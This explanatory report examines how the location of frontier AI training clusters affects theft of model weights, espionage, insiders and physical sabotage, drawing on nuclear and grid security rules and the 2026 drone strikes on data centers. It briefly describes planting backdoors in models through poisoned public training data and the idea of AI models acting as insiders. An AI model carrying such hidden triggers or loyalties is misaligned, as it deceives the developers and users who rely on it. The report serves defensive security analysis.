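# How the Siting of Frontier AI Training Clusters Affects Theft and Sabotage

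## What is a frontier training cluster, and what would an attacker want from it?

A frontier training cluster is the set of linked AI chips, with their power supply and cooling, on which a developer trains its most capable models. The largest clusters span many buildings, draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost tens of billions of dollars. A developer can't move a cluster after building it, so the site determines for years who can get close to the machines and how fast help can reach them. Most early writing on AI security dealt with theft by hackers and spies, but attacks on data centers in 2026 have made physical damage a practical concern too.

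### From chips to campus

The basic unit of a cluster is the rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall. The industry-standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. This rack uses about ten times as much power as one in an ordinary data center, and roughly as much as 100 American homes. Air cannot remove that much heat, so at most sites a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large machines outdoors release it into the atmosphere. Rows of these coolers are clearly visible from space, which is one reason a cluster is so hard to hide.

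Racks fill data halls, and a building may contain several halls. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts eight buildings of about 103 megawatts each at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt, bring in power from the grid, and gas turbines on the campus generate additional power. Sites also keep diesel generators for outages; the plans for one of the data centers Amazon built for Anthropic include 238. Fiber-optic cables connect the campus to the outside world.

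The largest site on record is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power in late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. IT power covers only the computing hardware; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. The second largest is New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon has 18 buildings running for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates its power at 1,037 megawatts and its cost at $39.3 billion, and projects nearly twice that power and cost in 2028. Abilene has 824 megawatts, at a cost of $31.2 billion. These figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an 80% chance that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

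An AI company often owns neither the building nor the chips that its model runs on. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI owns the chips at that site and shares it with two outside users, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. This matters for security because each company brings its own staff and contractors, and none of them controls everything on the site. A cluster is also not always a whole campus, because one campus can run many jobs for several customers and a training run may occupy only part of it.

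### How developers choose a site

Developers choose sites mostly for their power supply, and above all for how soon the power will be available. Time to power is the most important factor in the cost model in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, though policy debate tends to focus on energy prices and tax incentives. In established data center markets, a grid connection now commonly takes two to four years, according to Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*, and the congestion is pushing builders toward smaller markets where workers and suppliers are scarcer. A campus can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The wait for a grid connection can therefore be longer than construction, which helps explain why developers install gas turbines on site.

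Permitting also affects where developers build. Plentiful natural gas and light regulation attract large projects to Texas. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but to power it quickly, its builder installed turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there.

OpenAI's search for Stargate sites shows how it weighed these factors. Its *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Large AI Data Center Projects* asked for "Site (land and power) proposals". Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported more than 300 responses from 30 states, while eWeek's *OpenAI Stargate Builds the Power Backbone for AI* put the number reviewed at roughly 800, of which about 20 became finalists. Local governments offer tax abatements that can be worth billions of dollars, but the executives in charge said they cared more about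 energy and local support. Local support is not guaranteed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned any further data centers.

Security seldom comes up in discussions of where to build training clusters. Epoch AI's explainer lists the slope of the land, federal ownership and demand for "sovereign" computing as lesser factors in siting, but does not mention protection against attack. This is weak evidence of how companies choose sites, since they have little reason to publish their security criteria. But even research on some of the most heavily guarded land in the United States has started with electricity. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 17 Energy Department sites with a few private sites and retired plants by their potential to power AI. Pantex, the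 Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons, ranked among the top three.

### Training and serving

A training run has no customers waiting on it, so it can take place anywhere with enough power. Serving a language model, meaning running it to answer users, mostly doesn't require a site near those users either, though people often assume it does. Epoch AI calculates that a signal covers the 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, whereas a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds. Self-driving vehicles and some video games do need short delays, and American Action Forum's *AI Data Centers* notes that a fast fiber connection still matters for a site that serves customers.

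The need to stay connected limits the choice of site for serving a model. Customers expect a model to be available at all hours, so machines holding its weights have to answer requests from the internet. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats this as a hard constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate those machines. A cluster used only for training could in principle operate behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working on the highest level of AI security, lists whether serving could continue at that level as an open question (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Many campuses both train and serve models, so a developer that wants an isolated training cluster may have to give up some of the flexibility of sharing machines between the two.

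### What there is to lose

The best-studied target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They take up terabytes and are the product of the developer's spending on chips, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that are now several generations old. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, the thief needs only some chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart points out, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

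Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how behind a model. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them "algorithmic insights" and reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

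A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Many of the people who know these secrets may never enter the data center, and some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

An attacker might also try to compromise the integrity of a training run by changing the model without the developer's knowledge. *AI Integrity*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes attacks that make a model worse from attacks that plant hidden behavior in it, such as a response to a secret trigger or, in a more capable future model, a lasting loyalty to the attacker. In 2025, a security researcher working alone planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through public material that DeepSeek used to train it. Guards and fences would not have stopped that attack, because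 it required no access to a cluster. The site does matter, however, for attacks that involve tampering with the machines or the files on them.

Finally, an attacker might want to deny the developer the use of the machines. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center needs $38 billion up front, and any damage that stops it leaves that investment idle. The lost time could matter more than the hardware. Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, which gives a rough idea of how long it would take to start again from bare ground. Thiergart argues that once AI systems do much of AI research, a developer that loses weeks, or perhaps days, might never catch up with its rivals. Nobody knows how long a stoppage would have to last for that to happen.

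### Four threats

Physical sabotage is deliberate damage to the cluster or to the power, water and cables it depends on. It mainly denies the developer the use of the machines. State espionage targets the weights and the algorithmic secrets. Much of it happens over networks from another continent, but some operations require a close-access attack, in which a person or device gets to or near the site.

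Insiders are employees, contractors, builders and others who misuse their authorized access. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site for several organizations in July 2025, and Epoch AI doubts that anyone can completely vet such a workforce. Thiergart would also count AI models as insiders, since they increasingly act inside the developer's own systems. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with equipment or software before it reaches the site, or cuts off the supply.

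These threats overlap. An intelligence service can recruit a technician or tamper with a shipment of servers, and the access that lets it copy weights might also let it ruin a training run.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Discussions of AI security mostly use the terms of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password theft to armed break-in. It then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

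| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
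| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for SL3 describe the syndicates. RAND groups insiders with them because stopping either takes a similar investment, though an insider has far less money and skill and starts with access. The most capable states can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but reserve the SL5 type for a handful of targets. RAND is also less confident about defending against the SL5 type. It says an SL4 system "can likely" stop its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop its own. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. A draft standard for SL5 has appeared since.

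RAND's experts mostly agreed about digital attacks. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human spies, and about what the strongest attackers can do. Location matters most for these questions, so someone choosing a site would have to rely on the least certain parts of the scale.

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and set aside the integrity and availability of models. Its list of attacks includes an armed break-in to reach the weights, but not an attack meant only to wreck the site. A cluster could therefore reach a high security level and still be easy to disable.

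Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets, with five parallel levels that again cover only loss of secrecy. Their main tool is compartmentalization, which limits how much information any one person or system has access to. At the top level, staff would work on the most sensitive secrets only at approved, shielded locations. Their travel would be restricted, and they might live on site. Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against states.

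### The siting options

A cluster's location and its ownership are separate choices, and a real project can combine several of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | What it means | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| In or near a city | A commercial site in or beside a populated area | Public, workforce and emergency services are close |
| Remote | A commercial site far from towns | Few neighbors; staff and responders travel farther |
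| Military co-location | A cluster on or beside a military base | Armed forces control land nearby |
| Other government land | A company's cluster on civilian public land, such as an Energy Department site | The government is the landlord |
| Government-owned | A cluster that the state owns and runs | The state is owner and operator |
| Multi-site | One developer's training split among several places | More locations, with data links between them |
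| Foreign | A cluster outside the developer's home country | Another state's law, police and utilities apply |

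## How do nuclear plants, power grids and secret facilities protect a site?

Nuclear plants, electricity substations and secret government facilities can't move either, and their operators have decades of experience in protecting them. Much of what they do is meant to detect intruders early and get help there quickly. Both depend partly on location. But the operators have also had to decide which attackers to protect against, and they have mostly chosen weaker ones than a frontier AI developer may face.

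### The attacker a site must defeat

No site can stop every possible attack, so a regulator has to decide which attackers the operator must be ready for. The official description of those attackers is called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has had one in its rules since 1979. The NRC describes the threat in general terms and lets each plant design its own defense, which the agency reviews.

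The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, covers well-trained armed attackers who may come in several groups and have inside help, vehicle bombs on land or water, threats from insiders alone, and cyberattacks. It omits the number of attackers, which the NRC keeps confidential.

The NRC's list of attacks that nuclear plants must be able to defend against does not include attack from the air. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider air-based threats, suicide attacks and coordinated teams when it revised the list. The revision added suicide attackers and teams but left aircraft to the military and the aviation authorities. A separate 1967 rule says reactor owners do not have to design protection against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The rule followed an objection that a reactor planned in Florida might be attacked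 from Cuba. The government held that defending the country against other states was its own job.

This exclusion is probably the biggest obstacle to copying nuclear rules for AI. The attackers at the top two levels of RAND's scale, SL4 and SL5, are states. A design basis threat for AI data centers would have to specify which state operations a developer must stop at its own expense and which the government will deal with. No government has published one, though a voluntary draft standard for SL5 exists.

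### Detect, delay, respond

In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the US government's nuclear security research, developed the usual way of analyzing a site's security. The site has to detect intruders, delay them, and get a force there that can stop them. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) reduced the timing of these steps to a calculation that a programmable pocket calculator could do.

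The calculation gives the probability of interruption. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a later version for personal computers, defines this as the probability that the response force arrives before the intruders finish their task. An alarm therefore helps only if the intruders still need more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. If the intruders need three more minutes and the guards need five, the guards will arrive too late even with a perfect sensor.

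Let p be the probability that a layer of protection detects the intruder, and count only the layers that leave the guards enough time. The intruder gets past all of those layers unnoticed with a probability equal to the product of their (1 − p) terms. The chance of interruption is whatever remains, as Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants*, set out:

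P(interruption) = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Here is an invented site with three layers:

| Layer | Chance of detection (p) | Delay remaining after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.6 | 12 minutes |
| Wall | 0.8 | 7 minutes |
| Inner door | 0.9 | 3 minutes |

With the same equipment, the chance of interruption depends on how quickly the guards respond. If they need five minutes, detection at either the fence or the wall leaves them enough time, and the chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.92. If they need ten minutes, only detection at the fence is early enough, and the chance is 0.6. If they need 15 minutes, detection at either layer is too late, and the chance is zero.

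Now suppose that the owner has some money for improvements. A better sensor on the inner door would make no difference in any of these cases, because its alarm always comes too late. A stronger enclosure around the target that takes four more minutes to get through would help a lot, since it adds four minutes to the delay remaining at every layer:

| Response time | Original site | With four more minutes at the target |
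|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0.6 |

Four extra minutes of walking outside the fence would give guards no more time to respond, because nobody has noticed the intruder yet. If a developer advertises a large, empty site, the extra land gives guards more time only if the developer monitors it.

Guards who reach the intruders must also stop them, so Yadav and colleagues multiply the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards succeed. If that second chance is 0.8, the 0.92 above falls to about 0.74. The detection figures can also be too high. In the *EASI Model* appendix of *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a standard textbook, an alarm requires both that a sensor detects the intruder and that the alert reaches the response force.

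A more serious problem is that the formula treats the layers as independent. Yadav and colleagues list this among the simplifications that make the method tend to recommend too much protection, but the assumption can also lead it to recommend too little.

In practice, every sensor may report to the same alarm room. If the staff there have a one-in-ten chance of dismissing every alarm that night, the probability of detection drops from 0.92 to 0.83, and adding more sensors cannot raise it above 0.9.

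The guards' chances of stopping an attack also depend on what kind it is. They get a second chance to stop thieves who have to carry something out, but not saboteurs or anyone who can send a copy of the weights out over a network.

### Attacks the calculation does not cover

A drone or a missile crosses the fence and the wall in less time than any ground force needs to respond, so guards cannot stop it, however good they are. The owner has to rely on air defense, on a target that can survive a hit, or on the attacker's fear of retaliation. Of these, a private company really controls only whether the target can survive a hit.

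An attacker can also damage a site from outside the fence, without passing any of its security layers. Stand-off distance, the controlled space between the target and the nearest point an outsider can reach, helps protect against this. Nuclear plants must keep vehicles far enough away that the vehicle bomb in the design basis threat could not cause a meltdown. This distance is hard to provide at a training cluster because coolers, transformers and generators stand outdoors, often closer to the edge of the site than the chips.

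Insiders also defeat the calculation, because their authorized access lets them in with almost no delay. Detecting them depends on somebody realizing that a colleague's ordinary-looking action is harmful. Nuclear plants therefore run a separate insider program that combines background checks, drug testing and continued monitoring of trustworthiness with limits on who may enter which areas without an escort. If there is a credible threat, the plant must also apply a two-person rule so that nobody is alone in the most sensitive areas.

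### Nuclear sites

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a US nuclear plant has three zones: an outer buffer that the owner controls, a "protected area" inside it, and a "vital area" where access is most restricted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the plant must be laid out so that no one can reach vital equipment without passing at least two physical barriers. The plant must also staff two alarm stations at all times, and no single act within the design basis threat may be able to disable both.

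The rule also requires at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere. Filling ten posts around the clock takes 1,680 hours a week, or 42 full-time guards, not counting leave. Yadav and colleagues report that security forces make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several plants. The plant has to notify the police of an attack and, where practicable, keep estimates of police response times on file, but its own guards must be able to defeat the design basis threat.

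The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposes to drop the minimum of ten responders and let each plant work out how many it needs. A plant could rely entirely on police or other outside forces if the Commission approved this in advance. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

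The NRC argues that technology and design can partly substitute for guards. Its proposal would exempt a plant from most of the rule if the operator could show that no attack within the design basis threat would cause a large release of radiation, even if nobody responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that local police have other priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

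Both sides are arguing about the same tradeoff, in which moving responders off the site lengthens the response time and so requires barriers that hold for longer. A rule for advanced reactors already allows plants to rely on outside forces on the condition of "adequate delay", according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. The wider proposal was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same executive order.

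The Energy Department, which owns the US nuclear weapons plants, writes its own unpublished design basis threat for its sites. Its contracts require the companies that run the sites to meet it. Some of these sites hold nuclear weapons or the material for them, so they have some of the strongest guard forces in the country.

Security at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, failed badly in July 2012. Three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences and reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans and hung banners there, but did not get inside.

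Y-12 had sensors, barriers and armed guards, and the sensors raised alarms. But the Energy Department's inspector general found that frequent false alarms had led the guards to assume that alarms were false. A camera that should have shown the activists had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists was slow to take control of them. Y-12 stopped its nuclear operations for about two weeks, and its operator later ended the guard company's contract.

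The layers were not independent, because they all relied on the same people taking an alarm seriously. The activists were unarmed and wanted to be found, so the break-in is little evidence of how the guards would have performed in a fight. But it does show that fences, land and a large guard force are poor evidence of security unless somebody regularly tests them. A new data center campus, with thousands of builders coming and going, could easily produce as many false alarms as Y-12 had.

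### Power grids

On April 16, 2013, attackers disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, without entering it. Police arrived after the attackers had left and have never announced an arrest. Repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but a data center served by only one or two substations has fewer ways to do that.

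The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, responded in March 2014 by giving the industry's standards body, NERC, 90 days to write a physical security rule. FERC approved the result, CIP-014, that November. The rule is binding, and violators can be fined.

Under CIP-014, the owner of large transmission substations first studies which of them could make the grid unstable or set off cascading failures if an attack disabled them. An outside party checks the study. For each substation that poses this risk, the owner then assesses the threats and writes a security plan, which it carries out after another outside review. The owner can reject a reviewer's advice if it records its reasons.

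Unlike the NRC's rules, CIP-014 sets no minimum number of guards and no design basis threat. The owner decides what it is defending against and how. This makes sense for equipment scattered over a continent, most of which has no staff on site, but it means two owners can comply while providing very different levels of protection.

Which substations CIP-014 covers matters even more for AI. The rule is meant to protect the grid, so it covers a substation based on how much harm its loss would do to the wider network. A substation that supplies a $30 billion cluster and little else might not qualify. After an attack in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers in December 2022, FERC told NERC to review the rule, and NERC decided against extending it to more substations.

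### Secret facilities

US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive information in rooms or buildings called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Intelligence Community Directive 705 and the standards under it govern how SCIFs are built and run. These rules are designed to keep information secret and offer little protection against someone who only wants to destroy the building.

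The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) includes the floor, ceiling, walls, windows and doors in the perimeter. The construction must show visible evidence of any break-in and keep conversations from being heard outside. A specialist decides whether the building needs shielding against emanations, which are stray signals from equipment that can leak information. This decision is preferably made early, because adding shielding later costs much more.

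Protection of a secret facility starts before it holds any secrets. Each project has a construction security plan and a site security manager. US companies must do the design and construction using citizens, permanent residents or certain other protected people, unless the official in charge approves safeguards for others. Nobody may put unencrypted plans on an unprotected computer system. The developer of a commercial data center, by contrast, usually has to file plans for public permits.

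For alarms, the standard refers to the federal regulations on Top Secret information. When secret material is in open storage, outside a locked safe, responders must arrive within five minutes of an alarm. They have 15 minutes if the facility has "security in depth", meaning further layers around it that make someone more likely to notice an intruder before they get in. A guarded compound can provide those layers. As in the invented example, earlier detection makes a slower response acceptable. A remote campus that depends on the nearest police station may not meet either limit.

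A 15-minute response can still be too slow to catch a spy. An intelligence agency can tolerate this delay better than an AI developer can, because an agency that discovers a break-in can often limit the damage, for example by changing codes or warning its sources. A developer can't recall stolen weights, so it would have more reason to insist on stopping intruders before they finish, rather than only finding evidence of them afterward.

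SCIF standards would also probably be much harder to apply to a whole campus than to the few rooms where people discuss algorithmic secrets. Most SCIFs are rooms or parts of buildings. A data hall needs thick power cables, coolant pipes and network fiber to pass through its walls, and technicians constantly replace parts inside it.

### Which rules apply to AI data centers

In September 2024, the British government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, its first addition to the list since 2015. The designation gave them a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the security agencies and emergency services in a crisis, but it imposed no duties on owners. The government left those to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025. The bill covers larger data centers and deals mainly with the security of networks and information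 systems, rather than guards and fences.

The United States has not gone as far. The April 2024 presidential memorandum on critical infrastructure lists 16 sectors, none of them specifically for data centers, though many data centers belong to the information technology sector. Owners in a listed sector have access to government advice and warnings but are not generally required to meet a physical security standard. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic 2026), published by the think tank CSIS in November 2026, still urged policymakers to consider protecting the buildings and equipment behind the internet.

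The closest thing to an official US standard is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 800-239. It responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these data centers with scientific supercomputers and describes the threats to their hardware, software, stored data and management systems. Its recommendations include continuously checking every user and device, using hardware to verify low-level software, and designing training jobs to survive equipment failures.

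The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the buildings, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. They discuss insiders and tampered hardware as threats to the computers, but the draft contains almost nothing that would help someone choose between two sites. They also acknowledge that AI data centers lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices.

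NIST released the text as an initial public draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. Private companies don't have to follow it. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that this could change, because federal contracts often require companies to follow NIST guidance. This has already happened with SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls.

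The table separates what is binding from what is not:

| Document | Status | When it applies to an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| NRC physical protection rules | Binding | Only to a licensed reactor that supplies the site |
| Energy Department security orders | Binding by contract | If the operator's contract with the department includes them |
| CIP-014 | Binding | Only to transmission substations whose loss could destabilize the grid |
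| ICD 705 | Binding | Only to areas that handle sensitive compartmented information |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding by contract | If it serves federal customers whose contracts require it |
| UK critical infrastructure designation | Creates no duties itself | To data centers in the UK |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Voluntary draft | To the computing environment only |
| Draft SL5 standard | Voluntary draft | If a developer chooses to use it |

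A US developer that trains a model for commercial customers in its own data center could therefore fall outside every binding rule in the table. It would still have to follow building and fire codes and meet its insurers' and customers' requirements, but these aren't designed to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Existing voluntary standards don't fill this gap well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and tested their assumptions against a single-owner data center used only to train frontier models. It found that many of the controls are still useful but weren't designed for AI training. Developers either treat their clusters as ordinary data centers or improvise.

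It found that standards for data centers rarely recommend enough protection against emanations unless the site is classified, and that attacks on power and cooling controls deserve more attention when the attacker is a state. It also found gaps in how operators respond to suspected tampering. An operator may have to stop a training run to investigate, and the cost of the lost computing time is a reason to wait. Guards at a nuclear plant don't face quite the same choice, though the Y-12 break-in suggests that people find other reasons to discount alarms.

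The Foundation recommends starting from the strictest version of SP 800-53 and adding controls for AI, which would be quicker than writing a new standard. That seems reasonable for the computers, but it would help less with the site itself, where there is no description of the attacker, no maximum response time and no rule about who has to provide the guards.

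## What have attacks on data centers shown about sabotage?

In 2026, the armed forces of three countries attacked data centers. Iran hit Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March, Russia began hitting Ukrainian sites in September, and Ukraine hit Russian ones in October. These attacks provide figures for how long a large site stays out of action after an attack. They are much weaker evidence of how likely an attack on a training cluster is, because most of the targets were ordinary cloud sites in or near war zones.

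### Iranian strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, as Haranas reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS told its customers that the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted power to its equipment. Fire suppression also caused water damage at some sites.

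AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. If one zone has a fire or a power cut, customers who keep copies of their data in another can carry on. This works as long as the zones fail independently, which they mostly do in accidents, but an attacker can choose to hit several at once. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* treats the Gulf strikes as evidence that this system has limits when physical destruction reaches several sites in one region.

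In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Damage across several zones had also taken the Bahrain region offline, and CircleID reports permanent data loss there too. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out. AWS was still replacing equipment and promised an update "in the coming months".

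Some of the delay in those six months may reflect the risk of another strike rather than the wait for parts. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed, so an owner has reason to hesitate before installing expensive new servers in the same buildings.

### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia began its strikes on Ukrainian data centers in late September. One strike, on September 23, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, and at least six data centers have been damaged, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (Meduza, 2026) reports that eight or more companies had sites damaged or destroyed. Russia's Defense Ministry said the centers handled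 intelligence data for the Ukrainian armed forces.

Russian forces hit some of these sites more than once. Estimates of recovery time are usually based on a single attack, so they will be too short for a site the attacker can easily reach again.

Ukraine retaliated in October. In four days, its drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, a Russian technology company that provides email, payments, taxis and cloud computing:

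| Date | Site | Immediate effect | AI supercomputers on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown | Two |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Several modules disabled | None reported |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Complete shutdown | One |

After the first strike, Yandex moved work from Sasovo to its other sites, but connectivity on its network fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). After the third, Yandex advised cloud customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud. It had already arranged for three competitors to help take in those customers. Yandex apparently had enough spare capacity to cope with losing one site, but not three.

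Russians had trouble with payments, email and deliveries. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also lists problems at an airport and with glucose monitoring for people with diabetes. In Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, people could not order taxis or food through Yandex.

Yandex restored its services much faster than experts expected it to replace its damaged equipment. By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, it had restored the key functions of every service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Experts cited in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) expected the replacement to take about six months, while those in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) gave a range of months or years.

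On November 10, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. The remaining 2.84%, which Meduza estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes, was on badly damaged equipment and had no backup on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. By December 2, the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Disk, its file storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

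The strikes also led Yandex to withdraw its revenue forecast for the year and change its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes. An AI developer that rents its machines under similar terms would bear the cost of such a failure itself.

### What happened to the AI machines

Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers, and all three were at sites that Ukraine struck. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions. Ten days later, Yandex announced that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in playing down any damage, so its statement is only moderate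 evidence.

If the statement is true, the chips survived, but training on them stopped because the sites around them had shut down. For a frontier developer, that would be the most relevant fact from the campaign. On October 26, more than two weeks after the strikes, Yandex was still talking about bringing the machines back online.

Yandex could move its supercomputers because they were small. Its three damaged sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of the IT power at Colossus 2 in Memphis. At a little over 100 kilowatts per rack, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 has roughly 10,000 racks. To move them, the owner would also need another site with more than a gigawatt of unused power, which developers already wait years to get.

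Ukraine also struck an AI site that was still under construction. On October 14, drones damaged a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its leading AI developers. It was due to open in early 2027 with about 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Russian state media had reported that the center would house the country's most powerful supercomputer. The attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings.

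Sberbank's services kept running after the strike, and some commentators took this as a sign that the bank protects its sites better than Yandex does, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. That inference is weak because the data center was unfinished and had few services to lose. A strike on one of the bank's working sites would be a more useful comparison.

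Distance from the front did not protect the Balakovo and Sasovo sites, which are both hundreds of kilometers inside Russia. Ukraine struck the Balakovo site even though it is close to a nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. A data center can also become a target because of its neighbors. Yandex's Sasovo center occupies part of the grounds of a machine-tool plant that serves defense companies, and Meduza could not establish which of the two was the intended target.

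### Plots and attacks in peacetime

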